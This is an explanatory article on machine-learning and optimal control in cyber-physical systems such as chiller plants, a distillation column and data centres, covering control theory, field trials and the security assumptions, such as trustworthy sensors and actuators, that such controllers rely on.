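# AI in cyber-physical systems: optimal control and the security assumptions behind it

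## What a cyber-physical system is and where AI enters it

A cyber-physical system is a physical process together with the sensors, computers, networks and actuators that monitor and control it. An actuator is a device that acts on the process, such as a valve, a pump or a breaker. Power grids, waterworks, refineries and the cooling plants of large buildings are cyber-physical systems. Engineers call the hardware and software that run them operational technology (OT), to distinguish it from office information technology (IT). A mistake in OT can overflow a tank or burn out a motor, while a mistake in an office program usually produces wrong information.

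Much of today's operational technology (OT) began as machinery with mechanical controls, into which engineers later put computers. The 2023 *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* from NIST, the US standards institute, describes how systems that once ran in isolation on proprietary protocols now use standard computers, Ethernet and the Internet Protocol, which makes them easier for outsiders to reach. Operators now also want machine-learning components, which take their behaviour from data or simulation instead of rules written by an engineer, because they can save energy, material and labour. These components rely on the same assumptions as the older parts of the plant, for instance that the thermometer is right and that the command arriving at the valve is the one the controller sent.

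### One loop: the cooling of a large building

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a plant simple enough to trace through its full loop. The team, from DeepMind, Google and the building-management company Trane, put a learned controller in charge of the chiller plants at a university campus and at a building with a shopping centre, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

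A chiller plant makes cold water. Pumps send the water to coils around the building, where it absorbs heat from the indoor air and returns warmer. A chiller, in effect a very large refrigerator, moves that heat into a second water loop, and a cooling tower outside removes it by evaporation. Running the towers harder uses more electricity but makes the second loop colder, so the chillers need less power. The best balance shifts with the weather and the building's cooling needs.

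Sensors record temperatures, flow rates and which machines are on. The team kept 50 of the 176 available measurements, updated every five minutes. In most chiller plants, a list of hand-written rules called the Sequence of Operations determines which machines run and what setpoint each one gets. A setpoint is a target value that a controller tries to hold, such as 44°F for the water leaving a chiller. The learned controller set these instead. It had twelve outputs, which at one site included a temperature setpoint between 40 and 52°F for each of three chillers, the water flow through the condenser loop, and the number of pumps and towers in use.

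The team trained the controller by reinforcement learning (RL), in which a program learns a policy (a rule for turning observations into actions) that maximises a numerical reward accumulated over time. Here the reward was the negative of the energy used in each five-minute step. At every step the program generates up to 100,000 candidate actions. For each candidate, ten neural networks predict the energy use over the next fifteen minutes and the values of 24 quantities that have to stay within limits. The program discards candidates that would break a limit and usually chooses the one with the lowest predicted energy use, after a penalty for uncertainty. One time in twenty it tries a promising action whose outcome is less certain, to collect new information.

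The building management system checks the action, and may alter it, before passing it on. A smaller controller inside each chiller then holds the water at the setpoint. Five minutes later the sensors report the result, and the loop starts again.

An episode from these plants shows how much a learned controller depends on its measurements. The water in the common supply pipe had to stay at or below 45°F. A thermometer inside one chiller read 2°F higher than the thermometer in the pipe, although the two sat in nearly the same water, so a setpoint of 45°F produced a pipe reading of 43°F, which was colder than necessary. The controller learned from the data to use a setpoint of 47°F, which brought the pipe reading to 45°F and avoided wasted cooling, though no engineer had programmed it to do so. But the two readings alone do not show which thermometer had drifted, and if it was the one in the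 pipe, the water was actually at 47°F, above the limit.

### The same loop in symbols

Control engineers write x for the state of the process, u for the action and y for the measurement. Time runs in numbered steps k, which in the chiller plant are five minutes long. The simplest useful model is linear:

x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k)

y(k) = Cx(k)

The matrix A describes how the state evolves without any action, B how the actions change it, and C which parts of it the sensors measure. Real processes add noise to both equations.

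In a simple example with invented values, x is the number of degrees by which the water is too warm, and each unit of extra cooling, u, removes half a degree per step, so x(k+1) = x(k) − 0.5u(k). A controller that applies u = Kx reacts in proportion to the error, and K is its feedback gain. With K = 1, an error of 4 degrees shrinks to 2, then 1, then 0.5. With K = 5, every step overshoots, and the error goes from 4 to −6, then 9, then −13.5, even though the machinery and the sensor are the same. If K = 1 but the thermometer reads 2 degrees too cold, the controller brings the measured error to zero and the water settles 2 degrees too warm.

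Sensors rarely measure all of x, so many controllers compute a state estimate. They take the last estimate, use the model to predict what the sensors should read now, and correct the estimate by a fraction of the difference between prediction and reading, called the residual. The residual stays small when noise is its only cause. A large residual means the readings don't fit the model, so engineers attach an alarm to it. The controller of Luo and colleagues skips most of this and uses the sensor readings as its state, after automatic checks that fill short gaps.

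A network connects the controller to the plant, so each signal has a sent version and a received version. In *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries*, Teixeira, Shames and colleagues (2012) write u for the action the controller computed and ũ for the action the actuator received, and y for the measurement the sensor sent and ỹ for the one the controller received. They call the system's behaviour nominal if ũ = u, ỹ = y and no fault acts on the plant. The controller and the alarm beside it cannot check these equalities directly because they have only u and ỹ. Much of control-system security concerns what happens when one of the equalities fails.

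### Layers of control and the Purdue Model

The chiller's controller takes its target from a controller above it, and most industrial plants nest their control loops in the same way. At the bottom there is often a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that reads sensors and commands valves, pumps, motors or breakers. Above it, a supervisory control system sends setpoints and collects readings. Grids, pipelines and water networks, which spread over long distances, use SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) for this, and a SCADA control centre might poll its field devices every 5 or 60 seconds. Operators monitor the process on screens, where they can also change setpoints and control parameters.

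Chemical plants, refineries and nuclear sites typically add a safety instrumented system, a set of sensors, logic and actuators whose only purpose is to bring the process to a safe state when a measured value crosses a fixed threshold. Designers traditionally kept it physically and logically separate from the ordinary controls, so that a failure in those controls could not disable it. NIST notes that some newer products let the two systems communicate or combine them in one device. This gives operators more information but reduces the separation.

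The Purdue Model is the usual way to describe these layers. It numbers them from the devices connected directly to the physical process up to the business network. In December 2025, the American and Australian cyber security agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC), with seven partner bodies, published guidance on AI in operational technology that sorts established and potential uses of AI by Purdue level.

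| Level | What sits there | Uses of AI in the guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, actuators and other field devices | Supplying data to train predictive models or to find deviations |
| 1 | PLCs and other local controllers | Small pre-trained models for local anomaly detection, load balancing and keeping a known safe state |
| 2 | Supervision of one process or line, including SCADA and operator screens | Early signs of equipment trouble, with an alert to the operator |
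| 3 | Supervision of a whole site, including stores of historical data | Predicting maintenance needs; recommendations to operators |
| 4–5 | Business and enterprise networks | Language models and AI agents for workflows; analysis of OT and IT data, including threat detection |

Predictive models are the main type of AI used at levels 0 to 3. Large language models are typically used at levels 4 and 5, where they may process data exported from the plant.

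A level specifies where a component is located, but not what it may do there. For example, the chiller controller does supervisory work because it sets targets for a plant. In the guidance's examples for the supervisory levels, the AI output goes to a human as an alert or a recommendation. In the chiller plants, however, machines carried out the setpoints without anyone approving each one.

### Five jobs and their authority over the process

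It is more informative to ask what a learned component is allowed to change. A learned estimator, which turns camera images or many sensor readings into an estimate of the process's state, issues no commands but still affects the process indirectly. The controller treats the estimate as the true state, so an error in it affects the next action, as with the thermometer that read 2 degrees too cold. Limiting commands does not necessarily contain this influence, because a wrong estimate can lead to wrong commands that are all within the limits.

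Some components choose the actions themselves. *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, a 2018 conference paper, describes a program that controls fan speeds and water flow in the air handling units of a data centre's server floors. The program learns a linear model of the cooling from safe random trials. At each step, it uses the model to find the sequence of actions that best meets its objective, takes the first action, and then optimises again at the next step. This method is called model predictive control (MPC), and here the model is the learned part. A component that chooses actions can do anything the actuators can do unless something else in the plant limits it, and its mistakes affect the process within one step.

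When a program only chooses setpoints, more layers of control remain between it and the machinery. The chiller agent could set the water temperature to 52°F but not to 70°F, and the controllers below it kept running. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the agent as recommending setpoints, not replacing those controllers. In these plants, once an operator had flipped a switch, the building management system accepted the recommendations automatically, without a person approving each one. Control returned to the Sequence of Operations if the agent broke a limit by more than the tolerated amount, if it found no permissible action, or if either company disengaged it manually. An operator then had to flip the switch again to bring it back.

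A learned detector monitors the system for faults and attacks and raises an alarm when it detects one. It does not control the process unless someone has wired the alarm to a shutdown, but it does affect what operators pay attention to. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that false alarms can cause needless downtime, distract staff and lead to further human error. A missed attack is worse in one respect, because staff who rely on the detector may look less closely themselves.

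In the last and newest job, a language-model agent could rewrite a running controller's settings: its feedback gains, cost-function weights, setpoints and perhaps its logic. These settings reach the controller through a path called the parameter channel. The joint guidance advises operators to expect "intelligent devices" with AI for "engineering and modifying control", and recommends points of human intervention wherever AI updates control logic. It names no plant where a language model does this today, so the job is still more a prospect than a documented practice. The agent would have unusually large authority, because a changed setting stays in effect after the agent makes it. Changing K from 1 to 5 in the example above makes the temperature swings grow, even though nobody has touched the sensor or actuator and every reading and command is genuine.

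### Safety, security and the habits of the office

In OT, safety means freedom from physical harm, including death, injury, and damage to equipment or the environment. Security means resistance to an adversary, and specialists usually divide it into the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and systems. A plant can have either without the other. A boiler with a faulty relief valve is unsafe even if no attacker can reach it, and a burglar who copies the plant's drawings breaches its security without hurting anyone. The two can also conflict. Locking users out after three wrong passwords is good practice in an office, but locking out a plant operator during an emergency is hazardous. NIST considers any security measure that impairs safety unacceptable.

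Other office IT practices transfer just as badly. Many industrial processes run continuously, so operators often cannot restart a component, and owners schedule outages days or weeks ahead. The machinery may also impose limits. In the chiller plants, no chiller could cycle on and off more than once every two hours. The vendor and the plant must both test security updates before anyone installs them, and some plants run operating systems that their makers no longer support. Office computers last three to five years, while OT components often last 10 to 15 years and sometimes longer, and many lack the memory or computing power for encryption or error logging.

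Controllers also have to meet deadlines. The learned chiller controller had one minute to decide, much longer than a typical controller gets. *Physics, Cyber-systems & Machine Learning*, a response by Mertoguno, Briskin and colleagues to a US government request for comments in 2024, puts the typical controller at between 1 and 500 cycles per second. It argues that constantly encrypting and decrypting traffic on a plant's internal wiring would add too much overhead at those speeds. It adds that encryption would not help once an attacker has taken over the controller, because the controller would encrypt the attacker's commands too. The paper also argues that the slowness of physical systems can be useful. A large tanker takes minutes to change direction, so a brief enough disturbance in its computers may never affect its course.

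When its other defences fail, an office can restore its data from backups. Backups can also restore a PLC's program, but they can't repair a burnt-out pump.

### Why a chosen manipulation is not a fault

Engineers have long dealt with parts that fail. Luo and colleagues found sensors that stuck at one value, jumped, drifted or reported physically impossible numbers, and they handled these faults with inspection and automatic checks. The classic remedy for such faults is redundancy. Suppose a plant has three thermometers and uses whatever reading two of them agree on. If each has a 1 in 100 chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least two fail that year is about 3 in 10,000.

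The figure of 3 in 10,000 holds only if the thermometers fail independently. An attacker who finds a flaw in software that all three share can make them fail together. Mertoguno and colleagues call this a common-mode failure, and add that a compromised controller gives no obvious sign of a fault while it goes on driving the process under the attacker's control. Using different makes of component helps only if they don't share the flaw. NIST's guide covers safety systems and physical access, and cautions that redundancy may not be enough against a malicious attack, so Mertoguno and colleagues are too harsh when they say it is devoted solely to network security. But they are right that a barrier between networks does little about a malicious command that starts inside the barrier.

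Teixeira and colleagues express the difference between faults and attacks in a form that later work can use in calculations. They model a fault as an unknown signal, and the attack at each step as a function of the attacker's prior knowledge of the plant, controller and alarm, together with the data the attacker has gathered so far. A thermometer drifts the same way whether or not it has an alarm. Engineers set the alarm threshold so that noise seldom triggers it, and a steady drift in one sensor will probably cross it eventually, but an attacker who knows the threshold can try to stay below it. Estimating how often something happens is therefore suitable for faults, but a security analysis has to work out what a given attacker could bring about.

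A threat model describes what an attacker knows, can observe and can change. An eavesdropper can observe signals but not change them. An attacker who replays old sensor readings must be able to read and write to the sensor channel but doesn't need to know the plant's equations. A covert attack uses false measurements to hide the effect of false commands, which requires detailed knowledge of the plant and access to both the sensor and command channels.

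*Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* (2025), a review of the field, reports that research commonly assumes an attacker who has full knowledge of the plant, the controller and the detector, and who can alter some of the sensor or actuator data. The review mostly considers attackers who can alter sensor data or actuator data but not both, because an attacker with full knowledge and both kinds of access can mount a covert attack that is provably undetectable. A defence that works against a fully informed attacker should also work against a less informed one with the same access, but an attack that requires full knowledge shows that a weakness exists and tells us little about how likely anyone is to exploit it.

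A threat model has to cover more when the controller is learned. Besides the equations of the plant, an attacker may know or alter the training data, the trained networks, or the file in which Luo and colleagues recorded the limits their agent had to respect. They retrained the networks every day on the data collected up to then, so a false measurement that passed the checks could affect both the action for the next five minutes and, from the following day, the policy itself.

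## What "optimal" means for a controller, and what it leaves out

A controller is optimal when no other permitted way of running the process has a lower cost. Checking this requires a definition of cost, a model of how the process responds to actions, the constraints that rule out some actions, and a horizon, the period over which costs count. Together, these four things make up an optimal control problem.

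*Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Control of a District Cooling Energy Plant* (Guo, Coffman and Barooah, 2022) sets out such a problem for a plant that supplies cold water to a group of buildings and can store some of it in a tank. The cost of each step is the electricity price times the electricity used by the chillers, pumps and cooling-tower fans. The model tracks six temperatures and two volumes of stored water, and treats the weather and the buildings' heat as outside influences. The controller chooses how many chillers run and sets four flow rates. It must meet all the cooling demand and keep the tank between its minimum and maximum levels.

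The tank makes the problem hard. The plant can make cold water while electricity is cheap and store it until the price rises, so a decision made at night affects the next afternoon's bill. The true optimum therefore depends on future weather and demand. Real controllers for this plant can only approximate it because, as Guo and colleagues point out, computing it would require perfect forecasts.

### A problem small enough to solve by hand

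Linear-quadratic control is the standard case with an exact answer. The model is linear and the cost is a sum of squares. Take the process

x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k)

where x is a temperature error in degrees and u is the correction. Each step costs x² + u², so both error and effort count, and the horizon never ends.

Suppose the lowest possible total cost, starting from an error x, is Px² for some number P. That total consists of the cost of this step and the lowest cost from the next state onwards:

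Px² = min over u of [x² + u² + P(x + u)²]

Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives u = −Px/(1 + P). Substituting this back gives P = 1 + P/(1 + P), which simplifies to P² = P + 1. This is the problem's Riccati equation, and its positive solution is P = 1.618. The gain P/(1 + P) is then 0.618, so each step removes 61.8% of the error. An error of 4 degrees falls to 1.53, then 0.58, then 0.22.

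Starting from an error of 4 degrees, the total cost is 1.618 × 16, or 25.9, which is the lowest any rule can achieve. The total would be 32 if the controller removed the whole error at once, and 26.7 if it removed half of the remaining error at each step.

That result holds only for this cost. If effort is weighted ten times as heavily, so that the cost of each step is x² + 10u², the same calculation gives a gain of 0.27 and the error takes much longer to shrink. Each gain is optimal for its own cost, but the mathematics doesn't determine which cost the engineer should have written.

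### Model predictive control

The formula for the gain does not include limits, such as the most heat a chiller can remove. MPC replans at every step and includes these limits in its optimisation. Suppose the process above can cool by at most 1 degree per step and must never be more than 2 degrees too warm. It is on target now, but two steps from now a crowd will enter the building and add 4 degrees within one step. The linear-quadratic controller reacts only to the present error, which is zero, so it does nothing and the temperature rises to 4 degrees above target. An MPC controller with the forecast in its model calculates that the building must be at least 1 degree below target when the crowd arrives, so it starts cooling early.

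*Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) surveys what model predictive control (MPC) needs and what it guarantees. MPC needs a model that a computer can run, and often differentiate, while the plant is operating. It can guarantee that the process respects its constraints, to the extent that the model is correct, and it has a well-developed theory of stability. Designers usually add conditions on the end of each plan to keep the controller from steering into a state from which no permitted plan exists. If it reaches such a state anyway, the solver returns no action, so many practical versions replace strict limits with penalties for exceeding them.

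Computing time is the main drawback. When the model is linear and the cost function is quadratic, a solver reliably finds the best plan. With other models, it generally finds a local optimum, a plan that no small change would improve, and it may take too long to find even that. The district cooling plant is difficult because its equations are strongly nonlinear and the number of running chillers must be a whole number. Earlier researchers made the problem manageable by replacing the curves with straight segments.

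### Reinforcement learning

RL can find the same rule without knowing the equation of the process. Many RL methods estimate Q(x, u), the total cost of taking action u in state x and acting optimally from then on. (Maximising a reward is the same as minimising a cost with the sign reversed.) The best action is the one with the lowest Q. In the example, Q(4, 0) is 41.9, Q(4, −4) is 32 and Q(4, −2.47) is 25.9, so −2.47 is the best of these three actions.

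An engineer who has the model can calculate these numbers, while an RL program estimates them from experience. It takes an action, records the cost and the next state, and moves its estimate a little towards that cost plus the estimated cost of everything after it. If the states and actions are few enough to list in a table, these updates provably converge to the right values under certain technical conditions. Industrial processes have far too many states for a table, so engineers approximate Q with neural networks, usually without a proof that the resulting policy is optimal.

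The learned policy runs quickly because the heavy computation is done beforehand. In a simulation fitted to data from a campus in Singapore, Guo and colleagues' RL controller cut energy costs by about 8% compared with a rule-based controller that also used the tank and the electricity price. Published savings from MPC in comparable plants are similar. But Guo and colleagues warn that performance depends on many design choices, including which quantities to include in the state, and that when a policy performs badly, there is no principled way to tell which choice to change.

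Reiter and colleagues also collected studies that compare MPC and RL directly. When the model was known, most found that MPC did better, by less than 4% in cost in two studies and by 16% in a third. Some studies found that RL did better when the model was poor, but they did not test versions of MPC designed for poor models. RL policies also behave unpredictably in conditions outside their training data, where a model based on physics may still hold. Reiter and colleagues rate constraints as hard for RL to meet, because its policies tend to be too cautious or to violate them.

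### Learning from logs

An RL program learns what an action does by trying it, and on a live plant a bad trial could overheat a building or wreck a pump. Engineers with a good simulator can train the program there instead. Those without one can use offline RL, which learns a policy from logs of how the plant ran under an earlier controller. Luo and colleagues had no accurate simulator of their chiller plants, and started with less than a year of logs from the rule-based controller.

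Suppose the old controller for the one-line process always applied u = −0.5x. The error then halves at every step in the log. The true equation, x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k), fits this log perfectly, but so does x(k+1) = 0.5x(k), in which the error shrinks by itself and the action has no effect. A controller optimized for the wrong equation would do nothing, and on the real process an error of 4 degrees would stay at 4 degrees.

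Something very similar happened with the chillers. The rule-based controller had repeated many of the same actions throughout the logs, and networks trained on those logs predicted well from the sensor readings alone. Their predictions often did not change when the team varied the action. Ordinary measures of prediction error did not reveal this, so the team wrote a few dozen tests based on engineering knowledge, such as how energy use should change if a second chiller runs when demand is low. They then removed some of the networks' inputs so that the predictions would depend more on the actions. The networks still could not learn how the number of condenser pumps affected energy use, although these pumps use a lot of power.

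In the end the team trained the networks only on data from periods when the learned controller had run the plant, although the old logs were about ten times larger. So even with offline RL, the team still had to explore on live equipment, which it did in small amounts and within constraints. A month of operation yielded only about 10,000 examples.

Most offline methods penalize actions that are rare in the logs. The chiller controller did this through its uncertainty penalty, which grew with the disagreement among the ten networks. That disagreement should be larger for actions with little data.

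### What every optimum takes for granted

Whichever method produced it, a controller is optimal only if four conditions hold:

- The cost expresses what the operator wants.
- The model or the data represent the process.
- The measurements are true.
- The actuators carry out the commands.

All four are inputs to the optimisation, so solving it more accurately does not correct an error in any of them.

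They can fail without anyone attacking the plant. Scale, dirt and biofilm build up inside a chiller and reduce its capacity over months or years, and its efficiency jumps back up when someone cleans it. Recalibrating a thermometer also makes its readings jump, because the earlier ones were taken under the old calibration. The building management system could alter the chiller controller's setpoints, and engineers changed the software that carried them out several times during the trials. After each change, part of the training data no longer described the current plant.

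An attacker can break the same conditions on purpose. The last two are the equalities ỹ = y and ũ = u of Teixeira and colleagues, plus the requirement that the sensor was right to begin with. When one of them fails, the controller keeps minimising a cost calculated from the readings it receives.

### Efficient but unwanted behaviour

The objective function can be wrong even when every sensor and valve works. The chiller controller's reward for saving energy would, on its own, be highest with the plant switched off and providing no cooling. The operators' other requirements had to be written as constraints, and the team ended up with 59 on the actions and 24 on the measurements. Luo and colleagues found that facility managers could easily judge whether a particular situation was acceptable, but found it very hard to specify mathematically, in advance, everything that would make one unacceptable.

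Penalties do not avoid this difficulty. Suppose letting the water run one degree too warm saves 10 kWh an hour, and the designer sets a penalty worth 8 kWh for it. The optimal controller breaks the limit every hour because it still gains 2 kWh after the penalty. With a penalty of 12 kWh, it would stay within the limit. In MPC, a high enough penalty gives the same result as a strict limit whenever a permitted plan exists, but the designer has to know how high is enough. The chiller team found it very hard to obtain such values for their own limits.

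The optimal schedule also depends on what the controller minimises. A plant might need 100 kWh to produce an afternoon's cooling directly, at 20 cents per kWh, or 110 kWh to produce it the night before and store it, at 10 cents. A controller that minimises energy use would run the plant in the afternoon, while one that minimises cost would run it at night and use 10% more electricity. Either schedule could be the wrong one for an operator who wants to reduce emissions.

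A controller with a short horizon can miss later consequences entirely. The district cooling problem adds up electricity bills until a final step and puts no value on cold water left in the tank. A planner that solved it once, for a single day, would therefore end the day with the tank at its permitted minimum and no usable reserve for the next morning. MPC designers counter this with a terminal cost, an estimate of the future costs that follow from the final state. In the chiller plants, the networks had a 15-minute horizon, but stopping a chiller had consequences for two hours, so the team used hand-written rules for that decision instead.

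The errors that Luo and colleagues describe in their own specification were mainly constraints that were too tight. These are fairly easy to notice because the controller finds no permissible action or passes over one that the old rules took. The researchers report no harm from a missing constraint, but one would be harder to detect, because the controller keeps running and the energy bill falls while the damage appears in a quantity that nobody included in the specification.

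### The margin that efficiency uses up

Even with the right cost function, an efficient controller tends to run close to a limit. According to *A mixed-integer formulation for back-off under constrained predictive control*, the economic optimum of a chemical plant generally lies where constraints meet. Disturbances would push a plant operating there past its constraints, so engineers keep it some distance away, which they call back-off. *Profitable and dynamically feasible operating point selection for constrained processes* (2014) defines back-off as the gap between the actual steady operating point and the nominally optimal one. Back-off costs money, so *Economic plant-wide control design with backoff estimations using internal model control* looks for the control design that minimizes this loss.

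Suppose a server room must stay at or below 25 °C, and its temperature fluctuates around the controller's setpoint with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C. A warmer room costs less to cool, and an efficient controller uses a setpoint of 23.5 °C, three standard deviations below the limit. If the fluctuations follow a normal distribution, the room is too warm about 0.13% of the time.

Now the sensor begins to read 2 °C too low. The controller still brings the reading to 23.5 °C, so the true temperature averages 25.5 °C and is above the limit 84% of the time. With the same faulty sensor, a cautious controller that aimed for 21 °C would let the room reach only 23 °C. Before the fault, the cautious controller was worse by any ordinary measure, because it used electricity for cooling the room did not need.

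Better control can increase the exposure. An article from AIChE, the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, gives the industry's rule as "Narrow the variance, shift the target". If a new controller halves the fluctuations to 0.25 °C, the operator can hold the room at 24.25 °C with the same risk as before. The same sensor error then takes the room to 26.25 °C. With a crude controller whose fluctuations were 1 °C, the operator would have to hold 22 °C, and the error would take the room only to 24 °C, because the margin left for fluctuations would also cover the unplanned sensor fault.

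AIChE adds that control specialists narrow the variance, while operations staff are responsible for shifting the target. A person therefore decides how much of the margin to give up. When a learned controller chooses the setpoints, it also shifts the target, as the chiller controller did when it let the supply water warm to its 45°F limit.

The chiller controller allowed for some uncertainty. It rejected an action unless the average prediction of its ten networks, plus one standard deviation of their predictions, stayed within the limit. But this margin reflects disagreement among networks that all learned from the same thermometers. An error in one thermometer would shift all ten predictions together and leave the margin about the same.

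### Robust control and its price

Robust control accounts for bad conditions from the start by minimising the cost under the worst disturbance in a stated set, whereas ordinary optimal control minimises the average cost under random noise.

In *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2023) calculate how much performance this protection sacrifices. They start with LQG, which combines the linear-quadratic controller with an optimal estimator for noisy measurements. LQG performs best on average but can be arbitrarily fragile. In the classic counterexample, an actuator only slightly stronger or weaker than the designer assumed can make the loop unstable. The standard worst-case method, H-infinity control, is provably robust but tends to be too conservative in practice. Lee and colleagues seek a compromise by designing against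 both random noise and an adversary that chooses disturbances to maximize the cost function, within a limit on their average strength.

Their method also works on the one-line process. The adversary chooses a disturbance d, so that x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k) + d(k), and incurs a penalty of γ²d² for using it. A small γ keeps the penalty low and makes the adversary strong, while an infinite γ recovers the ordinary problem. A modified Riccati equation then gives the gain. The worst disturbance here is a steady push in one direction, and the table compares it with random noise of the same average strength.

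| Design | Gain | Cost per step, random noise | Cost per step, worst disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary optimum (γ infinite) | 0.618 | 1.62 | 3.62 |
| Moderate adversary (γ² = 4) | 0.758 | 1.67 | 2.74 |
| Strongest adversary the method allows (γ² close to 2) | 1.000 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The moderate design loses 3% of ordinary performance and reduces the worst-case cost by 24%. The last design reduces the worst-case cost by 45%, but its cost in ordinary operation is 24% higher.

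The amount of performance a controller gives up for robustness varies from plant to plant. Lee and colleagues prove upper and lower limits on this loss, and find that it is small where the actuators can readily influence every part of the state and large where disturbances strongly affect the process. Poor measurements also increase the loss, and in their simulations weak actuators and poor measurements made each other's effect worse.

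MPC has robust versions too, which plan for a band of possible futures and keep all of it within the limits. The band's width depends on whether the plan accounts for later corrections. If a disturbance can shift the temperature by up to 0.5 degrees either way per step, a plan with fixed actions has to allow for a deviation of 3 degrees after six steps. To stay below 25 °C, its target would be 22 °C. With feedback at the gain of 0.618, the deviation never exceeds 0.81 degrees, so the target can be about 24.2 °C.

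As Reiter and colleagues explain, robust MPC considers every trajectory that is possible under the given assumptions. The plan does not account for disturbances outside those assumptions, and the gains in the table have the same limitation. If a thermometer reads 2 degrees too low, the process will be 2 degrees too warm with every gain in the table.

A designer who wants protection from sensor errors has to include them in the set. For the server room, allowing for an error of up to 2 °C lowers the setpoint from 23.5 to 21.5 °C. If the sensor then reads 2 °C too low, the room is at 23.5 °C, as safe as it was with an accurate sensor. The operator pays for two extra degrees of cooling every day, and an error of 4 °C would still break the limit. Calibration records may justify the 2 °C figure for a drifting sensor, but an attacker who falsifies the readings can exceed it.

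## What learned controllers have achieved in working plants

Most research on learned control of heating and cooling stops at simulation. In *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning*, Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) reviewed 104 peer-reviewed papers and concluded that trials in real buildings are still rare. They ask researchers to improve their experimental protocols and report costs and labour. Savings reported in these trials range from under 10% to over 50%. Much of that spread comes from the baseline, the way of running the plant that each team chose for comparison.

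### The chiller trials

Luo and colleagues tested a learned chiller controller at a university campus and a commercial building, for three months at each site. It used about 9% less energy than a rule-based controller from Trane at the campus and 13% less at the commercial building.

The team had the two controllers run the plant on alternate days, because a chiller plant uses more electricity in hot weather and a month-to-month comparison would mostly reflect differences in the weather. They discarded the first two hours after each handover, when the previous controller could still be affecting the plant. They then grouped the remaining hours by outside temperature and cooling load, compared the controllers only within each group, and gave more weight to the conditions in which the plant had spent more time.

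It's hard to say whether a typical plant would save more or less than this. Engineers had retuned the old rules while preparing the sites for the trial, so the baseline probably performed better than the average chiller plant, and Luo and colleagues expect larger savings elsewhere. But the tests ran between the warm and cool seasons, and the controller saved most when it was cool outside and the load was low. At high load the machines run close to full capacity, which leaves the controller few choices. A test in high summer would probably have produced a lower figure.

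At one site the cumulative saving grew as the trial went on. The networks may have improved with more data, but engineers were also fixing software during those months, and the autumn weather left more room for optimisation. The team could not separate these causes because the trial was too short to run two versions of the controller side by side and average out the weather. For the same reason, they do not know how much each of their many adjustments contributed.

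The learned controller kept the measured quantities within their limits most of the time, about as often as the old rules did. The system's developers, who work at DeepMind, Google and Trane, measured the result themselves, and Trane supplied the baseline. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* classifies the work as two live experiments, which fall short of a lasting rollout.

### A distillation column in Yokkaichi

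ENEOS Materials has used a learned controller for much longer at its chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, which makes synthetic rubber from butadiene and other ingredients. A distillation column separates the butadiene from other hydrocarbons by heating the mixture so that the substances with lower boiling points evaporate first. The boiling points are close together, which makes the separation delicate. Operators want to keep the liquid level in the column steady and the product pure while using as much waste heat as possible instead of steam. Rain or snow can upset this balance by suddenly changing the air temperature.

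Operators used to manage the column by hand, adjusting two valves about every 15 minutes. They had tried to automate the valves with the plant's ordinary control system and with advanced process control, which uses a model to predict the process and adjusts setpoints accordingly. Neither worked, according to *"A world's first" is now routine*, a customer story from Yokogawa, which supplied the learned controller.

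Yokogawa and the plant's owner, then part of the chemicals company JSR, began the project in August 2020. They built a simulator of the plant and trained an RL controller on it. Engineers checked the controller against past operating data, including periods when something had gone wrong, and then against live data, while experienced operators judged its proposals. When the team could not explain the controller's behaviour or see a clear energy benefit, they retrained it.

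For the next six months, the controller could only propose settings. Operators reviewed each proposal and typed the settings they accepted into the control system. In *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a 2026 Control Global article sponsored by Yokogawa, ENEOS Materials manager Yoshiro Sakura says this long review reduced the risk and helped operators trust the model.

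The controller then operated the two valves for 35 days (840 hours), from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Yokogawa (2022) called this a world first, based on its own survey. The controller had more direct authority than the chiller controller, since no other controller stood between the program and the valves. But according to Sakura, "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". Fixed rules limited the settings it could choose, and the plant's existing alarms and interlocks, which block an operation unless certain conditions hold, stayed active. Operators could also switch the controller off and return to normal operation.

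During the 35 days, some operators phoned a colleague several times to ask if they could stop the controller, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. Nobody took over, and the companies say that all of the product met its specification. The calls show a limit of human supervision, because an operator who sees a strange valve movement cannot tell from the movement alone whether the controller has found a better setting or is reacting to a bad measurement.

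After a maintenance shutdown, the trial continued for most of a year. Yokogawa (2023) announced in March that ENEOS Materials had formally adopted the controller. According to Sakura, the controller has worked for more than four years without problems related to the model.

The best-known figure from Yokkaichi is the companies' claim that steam use fell 40% compared with manual control. According to a footnote, the baseline is the steam the plant had previously used to maintain the liquid level, not its total steam use. The companies have published the percentage but not the amounts of steam. They also do not report alternating days of manual and automatic control, or correcting for changes in weather, feedstock or output.

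The 40% also depends on the choice of column. Sakura says that ENEOS Materials did not want to replace conventional controllers where they already worked well, so it looked for a process that still needed frequent manual adjustment. That left unusually large room for improvement. A column that already runs well under automatic control would probably improve less.

The published accounts are also hard to reconcile on whether one model can cope with changes to the plant. The 2023 announcement lists as a benefit that the same model could stay in use after engineers modified the plant during a shutdown. But according to the customer story, a new and more stable version of the model went into use in April 2022, after a shutdown. The two statements may refer to different shutdowns, but until the companies explain this, the evidence that one model can cope with such changes is thin.

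### Data centres and power stations

Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, report that their program cut cooling energy by 14 to 21% at a large commercial data centre, over 2,000 hours of experiments. The program sets the fan speed and water valve of each unit that blows cold air into the server rooms, so a room with 11 units needs 22 settings. A fan's power use rises with the cube of its speed, so slowing it by 10% saves about 27% of its electricity. A program that coordinates all the fans can therefore save a lot of energy through small reductions in speed.

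The chiller team had to experiment on live equipment because their logs were too repetitive. Zhan and colleagues trained their program on existing logs alone and made up for the gaps by building some physics into the model. The model must predict the room's behaviour consistently forwards and backwards in time, and it includes a map of which sensors are close to which cooling units.

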